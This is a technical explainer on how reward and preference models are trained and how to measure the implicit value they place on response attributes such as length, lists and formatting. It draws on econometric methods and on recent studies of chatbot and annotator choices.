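# How to measure what reward and preference models value in a response

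## What a reward model is and what it means for it to value something

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, called a score. Developers train it so that responses people prefer get higher scores than responses people reject. Reward models are one kind of preference model. Preference models predict which of two responses people will prefer, and some do this without scoring each response separately.

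People use reward models because human judgement is slow and language models produce a lot of text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard stage in making chatbots, a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Another use, which takes less computation, is best-of-N sampling, which Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). It samples several answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the best one. Researchers also use the scores to evaluate language models and to label new training data. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used reward models to score five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then took the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as the preferred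 and rejected pair. If a reward model gives extra credit for bold type, a language model trained on its scores, or on data selected or labelled with them, can learn to use more bold type.

The score covers the whole response, which may be long, blunt, wrong about a date and full of bullet points all at once. Nobody specifies how much each feature should count. The model learns those weights from training data that contain only choices, and they are stored somewhere in its parameters. The weights therefore have to be measured, and the way developers produce the score limits what anyone can measure.

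### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a person chose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used human comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, marked a tie, or declined to compare them, taking three to five seconds on average. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of numerical ratings because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people preferred.

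For language models, labelers compare written answers instead of clips, and they often rank several at a time. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT project had labelers rank four to nine answers per prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs.

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ lets the scores $r_i$ take any value, positive or negative. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ the formula becomes

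$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Chess players will recognise the idea from Elo ratings, where the difference between two ratings estimates the chance that one player beats the other.

To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small output layer that produces one number. They then adjust the parameters to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all the preference pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one:

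$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss on a pair is about 0.44 if the chosen response leads by 0.6, 0.69 if the scores tie, and 1.04 if the chosen response trails by 0.6. Each pair therefore pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down, most strongly when the model has the order badly wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

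The Bradley-Terry assumption is convenient, but people don't quite follow it. It implies that a large enough gap in reward makes the choice nearly certain. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic because human raters make mistakes at some constant rate, however obvious the answer is, so they assumed a 10% chance that the rater had answered at random.

### Only gaps within a prompt carry meaning

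Take any quantity $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone, and add it to the score of every response to that prompt. In a comparison between two responses to the same prompt, the addition appears on both sides and cancels:

$$\big[r(x,y_1)+c(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_2)+c(x)\big] = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the loss, so even unlimited comparisons within prompts can't show which version of the scores is right. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that both versions also lead to the same best language model under the usual reinforcement learning objective, so the ambiguity does no harm there.

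Comparing a reward model's scores across prompts can be misleading, because the training loss only compares answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device". Suppose two answers to a cooking question score 1.0 and 0.4, and two answers to a tax question score 7.0 and 6.4. The model makes the same prediction about both pairs, because the gap is 0.6 in each. The scores don't show that the worse tax answer beats the better cooking answer. The trained network gives each prompt's scores some overall level, but the training data don't directly constrain that level. Now suppose that tax answers contain more numbered lists than cooking answers do. An analyst who pools all the answers and compares scores with and without lists will find a huge "value" for lists, most of which comes from the arbitrary levels of the two prompts.

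Asking people to compare responses to different prompts can fix the levels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proposes such comparisons for a different reason. The two responses in such a pair tend to differ more in quality, so annotators should label more pairs correctly. The usual practice is still to compare responses to the same prompt.

The size of a gap, unlike the level, does mean something. A gap of 0.6 gives

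$$\sigma(0.6) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.6}} \approx 0.65,$$

so the model predicts that people would choose the higher-scoring response about 65% of the time. Doubling every score would raise that to 77%, although best-of-N sampling would go on picking the same responses, because it uses only the order.

This conversion is only safe for scores that come directly from a plain Bradley-Terry loss. Some developers rescale the scores afterwards, and others change the loss. Llama 2's developers added a margin to the loss that required a wider gap between responses that annotators had rated far apart, so the formula no longer converts the raw gap into the model's predicted probability. Even with the plain loss, the 65% is a prediction of human choices and may be inaccurate.

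Small gaps deserve particular suspicion. Shinoda and colleagues give the example of two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One is well formatted and invents an "autumn hormone". The other is plain and correct. FsfairX, a publicly available reward model, scored the wrong answer at −3.0312 and the correct one at −3.0468. Best-of-N sampling would return the wrong answer, and a benchmark would record a plain error. But the gap is 0.0156, which under Bradley-Terry is a predicted preference of 50.4%, hardly different from a coin toss. (That both scores are negative means nothing at all.)

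### Three meanings of "the model values X"

An attribute is any describable feature of an output, such as its length, its use of lists, how much flattery it contains, or the apparent age of the person in a picture. The implicit value of an attribute is the change in score that goes with a given change in that attribute. An estimate of this value is incomplete unless it states what was held fixed. The value is called implicit because annotators only picked answers, and nobody set it directly. Comparing two implicit values gives an exchange rate, such as the number of extra words that offsets one factual error.

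When we say that a reward model values flattery, we are describing how its scores behave, not a desire. The phrase can refer to at least three different facts about those scores.

The easiest to check is whether outputs with the attribute score higher on average than outputs without it. This is the raw comparison:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{attribute present}] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{attribute absent}].$$

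It holds nothing else fixed, so it picks up everything that tends to accompany the attribute in that particular collection of outputs.

Someone else might mean that adding the attribute to a response, and changing nothing else, raises the score. Averaged over many responses, this is the average causal effect,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{\text{with}}) - r(x, y_{\text{without}})\big],$$

where $y_{\text{with}}$ and $y_{\text{without}}$ are two versions of the same response that differ in the attribute alone. Usually only one of the two versions exists, and somebody has to make the other.

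When researchers who have studied a reward model's internals say that it values an attribute, they may mean that some component, perhaps a group of neurons, becomes more active when the attribute is present, and that this activity contributes to the score.

All three can disagree about the same model. In a made-up example, most of the answers with exclamation marks in a dataset come from an old chatbot that makes many mistakes, so they score 0.4 lower on average than the answers without them. An experimenter then adds an exclamation mark to each answer that had none and scores it again, and the average score doesn't change. Inside the network, one group of neurons responds to exclamation marks and adds 0.3 to the score. The exclamation mark also makes the answer more informal, and a second group of neurons that responds to informality subtracts 0.3. The raw comparison is therefore −0.4, the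 average causal effect is 0, and the component that tracks exclamation marks contributes +0.3, and all three numbers are correct.

The raw comparison and the causal effect can easily differ in practice. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) added spelling mistakes only to film reviews that began with a vowel. A review's first letter should have almost no effect on its score, but the raw comparison showed a penalty for starting with a vowel, and the penalty grew as the researchers misspelled more words. Making the missing version of a response was also tricky. When they had GPT-4o rewrite one misspelled review to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6.

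A raw comparison can be useful even when it doesn't isolate a causal effect. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' increasingly frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Staff compared outputs for the same task with and without the two words, and in 76.2% of the datasets the Nerdy reward scored the outputs with them higher. This comparison holds the task fixed, but it can't separate the effect of the word "goblin" from that of the playful style around it, which the reward was meant to encourage. That hardly matters for explaining why goblins spread, because reinforcement learning makes the whole response more likely, including words that merely tend to accompany whatever raised the score. The causal effect is needed to tell whether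 deleting the word would lower the score.

Evidence from inside the network needs the same care, because a component can track an attribute but contribute little to its effect on the score. Shinoda and colleagues looked for neurons whose activity rose or fell with length, bold text and three other surface features, and froze them at their median values. On test pairs where the better answer was the shorter one, FsfairX chose correctly 77.93% of the time before freezing and 78.02% after. A simple penalty per character raised this to 85.12%. Either the frozen neurons had contributed little to the preference for length, or most of that preference affected the score in other ways. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, therefore measure separately how strongly the score varies with an internal signal for each attribute and how far the scores move once they edit the model to depend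 on it less.

### Image scorers, judges and implied rewards

All of this also applies to image reward models, which score a picture against a prompt. One can ask in the same three ways whether such a model values a smiling face. The questions also apply to a language model that developers use as a judge, by giving it a prompt and two answers and asking which is better. If the judge produces no score, one can measure the change in how often it picks an answer. Its choice can also depend on which answer came first, which cannot affect a reward model that scores each response separately. Lambert reprints a widely used judging prompt with instructions to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, but whether the judge follows them has to be measured.

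The least obvious case is a language model that developers train on preference pairs directly, with no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues call their method direct preference optimization, and they show that a reward is hiding in it. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for a language model $\pi$ that earns a high average reward without straying too far from a starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a constant $\beta$ sets how costly straying is. The best solution has a known form:

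$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term would take a great deal of computation, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. The remaining term, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, can go directly into the Bradley-Terry loss, and training the language model on that loss also fits the reward. The implied reward thus measures how much more likely a response is under the trained model than under the starting model. We can compute it for any response and see which attributes raise it.

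The answers may differ from those of an ordinary reward model, even one with the same origins. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same six language models, using the same preference data and loss. The implied rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new to both, but the ordinary reward models usually ranked responses more accurately when the test responses were paraphrased or translated. They suggest that an implied reward depends more on the particular words in a response, so much that training can raise the reward of one sentence while leaving that of a close paraphrase unchanged or even lowering it. If so, a measurement of how much an implied reward values politeness may depend a good deal on which polite words the experimenter used.

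## Choosing the quantity to measure, with help from economics

Economists can't directly observe what people value, so they infer it from purchases and prices. This lets them estimate what someone would pay for a feature that isn't sold separately, such as a hotel room's view. Measuring a reward model's implicit values is a similar problem, and economics offers a unit of measurement and some advice about which numbers are safe to compare. But some of its methods assume a market, which a reward model doesn't have.

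### From choices to utilities

Paul Samuelson developed the theory of revealed preference in the 1930s and 1940s. In this theory, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the first. Economists describe such preferences with a utility function, which gives each basket a number so that the shopper always buys the affordable basket with the highest number.

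Some combinations of purchases don't fit any utility function that counts more as better. Suppose coffee costs one dollar and tea costs two, and a shopper buys one coffee and three teas for seven dollars, although three coffees and one tea would have cost only five. The next week the two prices swap, and she buys three coffees and one tea for seven dollars, although last week's basket would have cost five. Each week she rejected a cheaper basket that she chose in the other week, and no such utility function can explain this loop. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that if a finite record of prices and purchases contains no loops of this kind, including longer ones that run through many baskets, some such utility function explains the whole record.

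A utility for whole baskets of goods doesn't tell us what any part of them is worth. In *A New Approach to Consumer Theory*, Lancaster (1976; first published in 1966) assumed that people have preferences over the characteristics of goods, not the goods themselves. Goods supply these characteristics in fixed proportions, so a hotel guest who wants the harbour view has to take the room's floor, minibar and price too. A response to a prompt is likewise a bundle of attributes.

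Real choices also vary. The same person may choose differently on two occasions, and two annotators may disagree about the same pair of answers. Daniel McFadden, whose work on such choices includes *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972), treated utility as partly random. Option $i$ has utility $U_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $V_i$ depends on the attributes in the analysis and $\varepsilon_i$ stands for everything else, and the person picks the option with the higher total. Assume that the random terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below $\varepsilon$ is $\exp(-e^{-\varepsilon})$. The probability of choosing option 1 over option 2 is then

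$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\varepsilon}\exp(-e^{-\varepsilon})\,\exp\!\big(-e^{-(\varepsilon+V_1-V_2)}\big)\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_1-V_2)}} = \sigma(V_1-V_2).$$

The first two factors give the density of $\varepsilon_1$, and the third is the probability that $\varepsilon_2$ is small enough for option 1 to win. This is the logit model for two options, and replacing $V$ with $r$ gives the Bradley-Terry formula. Training a reward model on preference pairs therefore means fitting a random utility model in which a neural network computes $V$.

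The shared formula doesn't prove that annotators have stable utilities. McFadden (1976) pointed out in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that analysts can use, or misuse, the logit without any theory of choice. Even when scores predict choices well, those choices may not reflect what people would endorse.

### The exchange rate between two attributes

Take a reward model in which adding a list to a response raises the score by 0.6 and adding 100 words raises it by 0.2, with everything else fixed. Each extra word is worth 0.002, so the list is worth

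$$\frac{0.6}{0.002} = 300 \text{ words}.$$

Removing the list and adding 300 words leaves the score unchanged, so the list adds as much to the score as 300 words do. Economists call this ratio between two attributes a marginal rate of substitution, or willingness to pay when the second attribute is money.

The exchange rate of 300 words per list is easier to compare across models than the raw coefficient of 0.6, because a score has no natural unit. If a developer multiplies every score by ten, a list adds 6 and 100 words add 2, but a list is still worth 300 words. Models can also differ in scale without anyone rescaling them. If the random terms in McFadden's model have spread $\lambda$, the choice probability becomes $\sigma\big((V_1-V_2)/\lambda\big)$, and we can't tell from choices alone whether the values are large or the spread is small. If two groups of annotators have identical tastes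 but one is careless, a reward model that learns from the careless group will have smaller gaps between its scores and a smaller raw coefficient for lists. An analyst who compared the coefficients would conclude that this model values lists less, even though both models have the same exchange rate between lists and words.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change any exchange rate. A nonlinear transformation, such as one that squeezes all scores between 0 and 1, preserves the exchange rate for very small changes to a given response, because it multiplies both effects by the same local slope. But it can alter the ratios of large changes or of averages over many responses.

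A ratio also doesn't show how strongly each attribute affects the score. If the list adds 0.006 and 100 words add 0.002, the exchange rate is still 300 words, but either attribute could change the choice only when two responses are nearly tied. It therefore makes sense to report the score changes as well, since for a plain Bradley-Terry model they can be converted into predicted choices.

The ratio is also imprecise when its denominator is small. If the effect of 100 words could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, the list is worth anywhere from 200 to 600 words, and if the effect could be zero, there is no upper limit. Economists like money as a common unit because people nearly always want more of it. No attribute of a response raises a reward model's score that reliably. A model may score responses higher for extra words up to some length and lower after that. The figure of 300 words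 would then hold only for fairly short responses, and in long ones no number of extra words would make up for a missing list.

### A price is not a score

When economists can't observe people's choices, they can often use prices instead. They fit a hedonic regression, which predicts an item's price from its attributes, and interpret the coefficients as the attributes' implicit prices. *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI* (Bajari, Cen and colleagues, 2021) traces the method to work by Court in 1939 and Griliches in 1961.

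Sherwin Rosen's theory of 1974 explains when an implicit price measures what buyers value. Buyers have utilities over attributes, producers have costs that depend on attributes, and competition settles a price $H(x)$ for each bundle $x$. In a simple version, a buyer with income $m$ chooses the bundle that maximises $V(x) + m - H(x)$. At her best choice, for any attribute $x_k$ that varies continuously,

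$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_k} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial x_k}.$$

If a slightly larger room had cost her less than the extra space was worth to her, she would have booked one. So the slope of the price function at the room she booked equals her willingness to pay for a little more space.

Bajari and colleagues built a hedonic model whose attributes come from neural networks instead of a checklist. They used Amazon's own clothing sales from 2013 to 2018, which covered tens of millions of products. BERT, a language model, turned each product's title and description into a long string of numbers, and ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, did the same for its photograph. A further network condensed these into 256 numbers per product and applied a separate set of weights for each month to predict that month's price. The researchers then tested several methods on products that they had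 kept out of training:

| Method | Share of price variation explained |
|---|---|
| Linear regression on product categories | 30–45% |
| Linear regression on the text and image numbers | 55–65% |
| Decision trees on the text and image numbers | 70–80% |
| Separate neural network for each month | 75–85% |
| One neural network for all months | 80–90% |

Richer descriptions account for the first jump. The later ones come from methods that let attributes combine in ways a simple sum can't, and then from learning about all the months together. An analyst of reward scores should likewise expect that a short list of hand-picked attributes may miss much of what moves the score, and that the value of one attribute may depend on the others.

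A reward model has much the same form as this price model. Both condense their input into a list of numbers and pass them through a simple output layer. But high accuracy doesn't establish what any named attribute is worth. The price model's 256 numbers are unlabeled, and Bajari and colleagues didn't need labels because they wanted accurate prices for an inflation index, not the value of a particular attribute such as a longer sleeve.

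They also warn against overinterpreting the slopes. Under suitable assumptions, for instance that the missing attributes are unrelated to the measured ones, the slope of the estimated price function gives buyers' average willingness to pay for an attribute. But that average holds only for the mix of products and buyers in the market's current equilibrium, and the price function can't be used to infer anything outside it. If every hotel in a city gained a harbour view, the premium for a view would probably fall, but we couldn't predict by how much from a regression on the old prices.

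A reward score doesn't depend on a market equilibrium, because no seller sets it and no rival product pushes it down. In a competitive market, bold type would fetch almost nothing however much readers liked it, because it costs nothing to produce. But a fixed reward model gives a response the same credit for bold type whether one response uses it or all of them do. The reward model also has no budget, so credit for a list doesn't reduce the credit available for accuracy. (Reinforcement learning does include a penalty for straying from the starting model, but it restrains the language model being trained, not the reward model.) The score is therefore closer to the buyer's utility $V$ than to the price $H$. Its slope is already the implicit value, so we don't need a theory of markets to get from one to the other.

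Measurement is easier here because anyone with access to a reward model can write a new response and score it, whereas nobody can look up the price of a room in a market that doesn't exist. Part of the warning still applies, because a regression on existing responses gives average slopes for that collection. A collection with longer answers or other topics may give different slopes for the same reward model. Very unusual responses are also easy to score, but the human choices in the training data may have had little influence on those scores.

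### What a consistency test can catch

Looking for loops is pointless when a reward model scores answers to a single prompt. Scores are numbers, so if answer A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. This holds even if the annotators constantly contradicted one another, because training reduces all their choices to one ranking.

Models that compare two answers directly are not guaranteed to rank answers consistently. A language model acting as a judge could pick A over B, B over C and C over A, and then no set of scores could reproduce its choices. A tester can check for this by presenting every pair from a group of answers, in both orders, and counting how many such loops appear.

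The Bradley-Terry model makes a stricter prediction about how often the judge picks each answer. Suppose a judge prefers A to B 65% of the time and B to C 65% of the time. Each figure corresponds to a score gap of about 0.6, so the gap between A and C should be about 1.2, and the judge should prefer A to C about 77% of the time. If the real figure is 60%, the preferences don't form a loop, but no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits them. An exchange rate from a logit would then be at best a rough summary.

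A valuation can also fail in ways other than loops. *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?* (Auer, 2026) used households' breakfast cereal purchases to test whether values for characteristics such as sugar and sodium could explain what each household paid and chose. A household's records could fail because prices didn't break down into values for the listed characteristics, for example if it bought two cereals with identical listed contents at different prices. They could also fail because the household's choices contradicted each other, even though prices did break down this way. Describing cereals by their characteristics sharply reduced the share of households whose records passed, although many of the price mismatches were small in dollar terms.

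Breaking a reward model's score down into values for listed attributes can fail. Two answers to the same prompt with the same length, tone and number of lists may score very differently, and no set of values for those three attributes can explain the gap. Habit, Auer's main subject, is less of a concern, because when a reward model scores each response separately, earlier responses don't affect later scores. For a person, eating sugar today may change how much she enjoys it tomorrow, so what she pays can reflect both days.

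A reward model's exchange rates can vary across prompts even if its preferences are consistent within each one, so how much they vary has to be measured. The simplest textbook theory assumes that a person's tastes are the same in every shop. But a reward model takes the prompt as an input, so it could value a list as much as 300 words of length in a recipe and penalise a list in a letter of condolence.

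Averaging over prompts also needs care. Suppose a list is worth 0.6 and a word 0.002 on one prompt, while on another they are worth 0.1 and 0.004. The exchange rates are 300 and 25 words, with an average of about 163. Dividing the average value of a list by the average value of a word gives

$$\frac{(0.6+0.1)/2}{(0.002+0.004)/2} = \frac{0.35}{0.003} \approx 117.$$

Both are legitimate averages, but neither describes either prompt, so the spread is worth reporting too.

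### What chatbots choose

Two studies from 2026 apply these economic methods to language models. Both have a chatbot make the choices a person would normally make, and neither examines a reward model's scores. A reward model may have helped train the chatbot, but the chatbot's choices also depend on its pretraining text, its other training and the role the prompt gives it. The studies are useful here for their methods and for showing how easily their estimates changed.

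*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) takes its attributes from a 2015 study of what guests would pay for rooms at a Hong Kong hotel. The rooms differed in view, floor, access to a club, contents of the free minibar, use of a smartphone, cancellation terms and price, which ran from 1,600 to 3,200 Hong Kong dollars a night. The researchers paired the 480 possible rooms at random into 240 choices. Market researchers call this a conjoint design, in which several attributes vary at once and a statistical model separates their effects.

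The researchers told each chatbot to decide on a user's behalf and answer only A or B. They fitted a logit model to the answers and calculated willingness to pay from the ratio of each attribute's coefficient to the price coefficient. They then repeated the experiment with the order of the two rooms swapped in every pair. The table gives the estimates in Hong Kong dollars, with those from the swapped run after the slash.

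| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 241 / 381 | 771 |
| Each higher floor | 8 / 28 | 11 / 4 | 18 / 9 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 721 / 810 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in minibar | 325 / 517 | 304 / 211 | 68 / 101 | 226 |
| Smartphone | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 12 / 160 | 164 |
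| Free cancellation | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 378 / 377 | 122 |

The 12 for Gemini's smartphone is probably a slip, because the coefficients in the same paper imply about 120.

The first run shows why raw coefficients mislead. Gemini's coefficient for the view was 2.18, about four times Llama's 0.53, yet in money the view was worth less than half as much to Gemini as to Llama, because Gemini's price coefficient was nearly nine times Llama's. The listed attributes predicted Gemini's choices much better, which tends to make a logit's coefficients larger. Dividing by the price coefficient corrects for this difference in scale but not for other weaknesses in the data. Once the researchers swapped the rooms, the view's estimated value was higher for Gemini than for Llama.

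The prompt's wording also affected the valuations. All three chatbots valued club access far more than the hotel's guests did, and the prompt described the club in detail, mentioning breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When the researchers shortened the description to mention only access, Llama's valuation of it fell from 1,874 to 864.

The largest shifts came from telling the chatbot about the user. For a business traveller whose company was paying, the value of club access rose to between 9,746 and 14,162, several times the price of the most expensive room. Every other attribute became more valuable too, as one would expect if the chatbots gave less weight to price, since each value is a ratio with the price coefficient as its denominator. When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time, so the researchers couldn't fit a logit.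 They had already dropped several smaller models, which tended to pick the first room whatever it offered or gave estimates that implied a preference for higher prices.

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff working paper, tested ten open-weight models with the dictator game. Player A offers player B a share of a pot of money. If B refuses, A keeps everything, so a purely self-interested A offers nothing. Most models offered close to half, but Gemma 3 offered nothing. The size of the pot made almost no difference.

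To turn offers into utilities, the researchers assumed that player A values an offer at

$$v(p) = (1-p) - \alpha\max(1-2p,0) - \beta\max(2p-1,0),$$

plus Gumbel noise, as in McFadden's model. Here $\alpha$ measures dislike of ending up with more than the other player and $\beta$ dislike of ending up with less. While the offer is below half, each extra dollar costs A one dollar and reduces the penalty for inequality by $2\alpha$, so an even split becomes the best offer once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5. Converted from the logarithms in the paper, the estimates of $\alpha$ run from about 1.5 to 3.7 for eight of the models. Llama 4 Maverick's was about 0.2, and Gemma 3's constant zeros allowed no estimate. Cook and colleagues compare these with human averages of about 0.4 for $\alpha$ and 0.5 for $\beta$.

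These preferences for fairness depended heavily on how the game was described. Llama 4 Scout offered about 1% of the pot when asked to advise player A, but about 45% when told to play as player A. When the researchers kept the payoffs but described a currency trader deciding what discount to offer a buyer, both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero. Some models had cited published research on bargaining games to explain their even splits, so the high estimates of $\alpha$ may partly reflect recall of well-known experiments. Personas, which had shifted the hotel values so much, explained only a few percent of the variation in offers for every model tested with them except Gemma 3.

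The researchers also ran a job-search task, in which the model either accepts a permanent wage or collects unemployment benefit and waits for another offer. A consistent model accepts wages above some threshold, refuses those below it, and never accepts a wage lower than the benefit. Mistral v0.3, the smallest model, accepted almost any wage, and essentially no level of patience could explain its choices. Larger models did better, but their average estimated discount factors (the weight on next period's income relative to this period's) ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. For a single model and wording, the estimates typically had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 as the task's wages, benefits and risks changed.

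## Finding the attributes that matter

The hotel study began with seven attributes that market researchers had already settled on. No such agreed list exists for chatbot responses, so an analyst has to write one, extract one from data, or have a language model propose candidates and test them. An attribute left off the list gets no value, and its effect on the score may be included in the values of attributes that tend to occur with it.

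### Writing the list in advance

Writing a list of attributes takes almost no effort, and an analyst can use the same list to measure many reward models. An analyst who only wants to know how a reward model treats a known attribute, such as flattery, doesn't need a method for discovering attributes.

But the list contains only what somebody thought of. A sensible list would not have included goblins before OpenAI's models began mentioning them. If a list covers little of the variation between responses, it may be missing attributes. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) measured this coverage for lists written by a language model. They gave the model pairs of options, asked it for reasons to choose each one, and had it condense the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions. They then compared the dimensions with embeddings of the options. An embedding is a list of numbers,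 here 4,096 of them, that a neural network assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

For wines, 15 dimensions such as acidity and sweetness captured 17.2% of the variation between embeddings, which was 53% of what the best possible set of 15 directions, named or not, would have captured. For chatbot responses, the model generated conciseness, structure, actionability, clarity, emotional resonance, depth and nine others. These overlapped much more than the wine dimensions did and captured only 6.2% of the variation, or 14.4% of the best possible figure, so they leave out most of what distinguishes one response from another.

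Some of what the list leaves out may not matter to anyone. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments on films and moral dilemmas, ten named dimensions predicted people's choices about as well as the ten directions with the most variation, although they covered only about half as much of that variation. They ran no such experiment on chatbot responses, so the low coverage there is a reason to suspect, but doesn't prove, that the list misses what people care about.

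### Extracting attributes from people's choices

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) starts from preference data instead of a list of attributes. Its method finds ways in which the two responses in a pair regularly differ, then checks which differences predict the annotators' choices. The results describe what people chose. A reward model trained on the same data may pick up the same preferences, but the method doesn't use a reward model's scores.

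Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from the preferences its annotators express. A dataset can measure a preference for a feature, such as formality, only if paired responses differ in that feature. If the two responses to every prompt are equally formal, the annotations can't show whether people like formality, however many annotators there are. Annotators express a measurable preference if the feature also predicts which response they choose. Developers can check what a dataset can measure before paying anyone to compare responses, because it depends only on the responses themselves.

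Annotators for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, were told to start conversations that touched on their values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether they engage with topics such as abortion at all. Community Alignment's responses came from one model instructed to write four answers that reflected diverse values, and they differ more in content. For example, one answer might recommend practical steps and another a change of mindset. PRISM would be a poor dataset for measuring a preference between those two kinds of advice, however many people took part.

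The method itself begins by turning each response into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtracting one from the other:

$$e_\Delta = e(y_A) - e(y_B).$$

This difference reflects how the two responses differ in meaning, but a reader can't interpret its individual numbers. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network, makes it readable by converting $e_\Delta$ into 32 features. For a typical pair, the network sets all but about four features to zero, and it is trained to rebuild $e_\Delta$ from the rest. Because so few features are available, each one has to represent a difference that recurs across many pairs. A positive value means that response A shows more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does. The embeddings here come from a general-purpose OpenAI model, whereas other researchers train sparse autoencoders on a reward model's own activations.

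The choice of 32 features is a judgement call. On Community Alignment, an autoencoder with 128 features produced 72 distinct features with usable names, while the one with 32 produced 24. But larger autoencoders also produced more near-duplicates, and they didn't predict choices any better across the datasets.

GPT-5 then names each feature by reading five pairs in which it is strongly active and describing what separates the two responses. It does this five times, with different examples each time. To check a description, GPT-5-mini reads 300 new pairs and picks the response that fits it better, or neither. The correlation between these choices and the feature's actual values is the description's fidelity. Movva and colleagues keep the description with the highest fidelity and drop the feature if that correlation isn't statistically significant. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features survived,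 compared with only 4.9 when they replaced the autoencoder with principal components, a standard way of condensing data. Even with the autoencoder, fidelity averaged just 0.33, so the names are rough, and the researchers recommend looking at example pairs before drawing conclusions from a name.

The last step is a logistic regression for each feature:

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma\big(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta\big).$$

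Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, and $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count. Controlling for length keeps a feature from looking like a preference just because it is common in long answers, although its coefficient can still reflect the effects of other features that occur alongside it. To make the coefficients easier to interpret, Movva and colleagues convert them into changes in win rate. Each is the difference in a response's predicted chance of winning when it shows more of the feature than the other response does, with length held constant.

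### How much the features explain

To see what the features miss, the researchers compared them with a reward model fine-tuned on the same choices. They measured both by AUC, the chance that a model predicts a higher probability of A winning for a random pair that A won than for a random pair that B won. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over five datasets, the features reached 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, so a handful of named features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

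The results behind the average vary widely by dataset. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots, the features reached 0.700 and the reward model 0.716. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations from Anthropic, the figures were 0.587 and 0.789. A regression on the full embeddings reached only 0.647 on HH-RLHF, so most of the gap there existed before the autoencoder was applied. The embeddings lacked information that the reward model used. Some of that information concerned how a response fits its prompt, since adding terms that combined the prompt and response embeddings raised the figure to 0.674.

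Correctness is probably the most important attribute the method misses. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, from all their datasets. They reasoned that correctness might dominate people's choices on such questions and that embeddings were unlikely to capture it. An analyst who treated their features as a complete list would have no measure of how much a model values correctness.

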